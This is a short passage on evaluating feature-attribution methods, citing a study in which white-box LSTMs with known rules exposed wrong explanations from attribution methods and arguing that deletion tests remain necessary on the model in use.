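One can also test a scoring method on a hand-built network whose rules are known. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs that solve simple tasks perfectly, and all five attribution methods in the study gave wrong explanations for them. Methods that trace the output back through an LSTM therefore need testing as much as composite scores do. Planted causes and hand-built networks can expose a bad scoring method, but a method that passes could still fail on the model in use, so the deletion test is still needed on that model.
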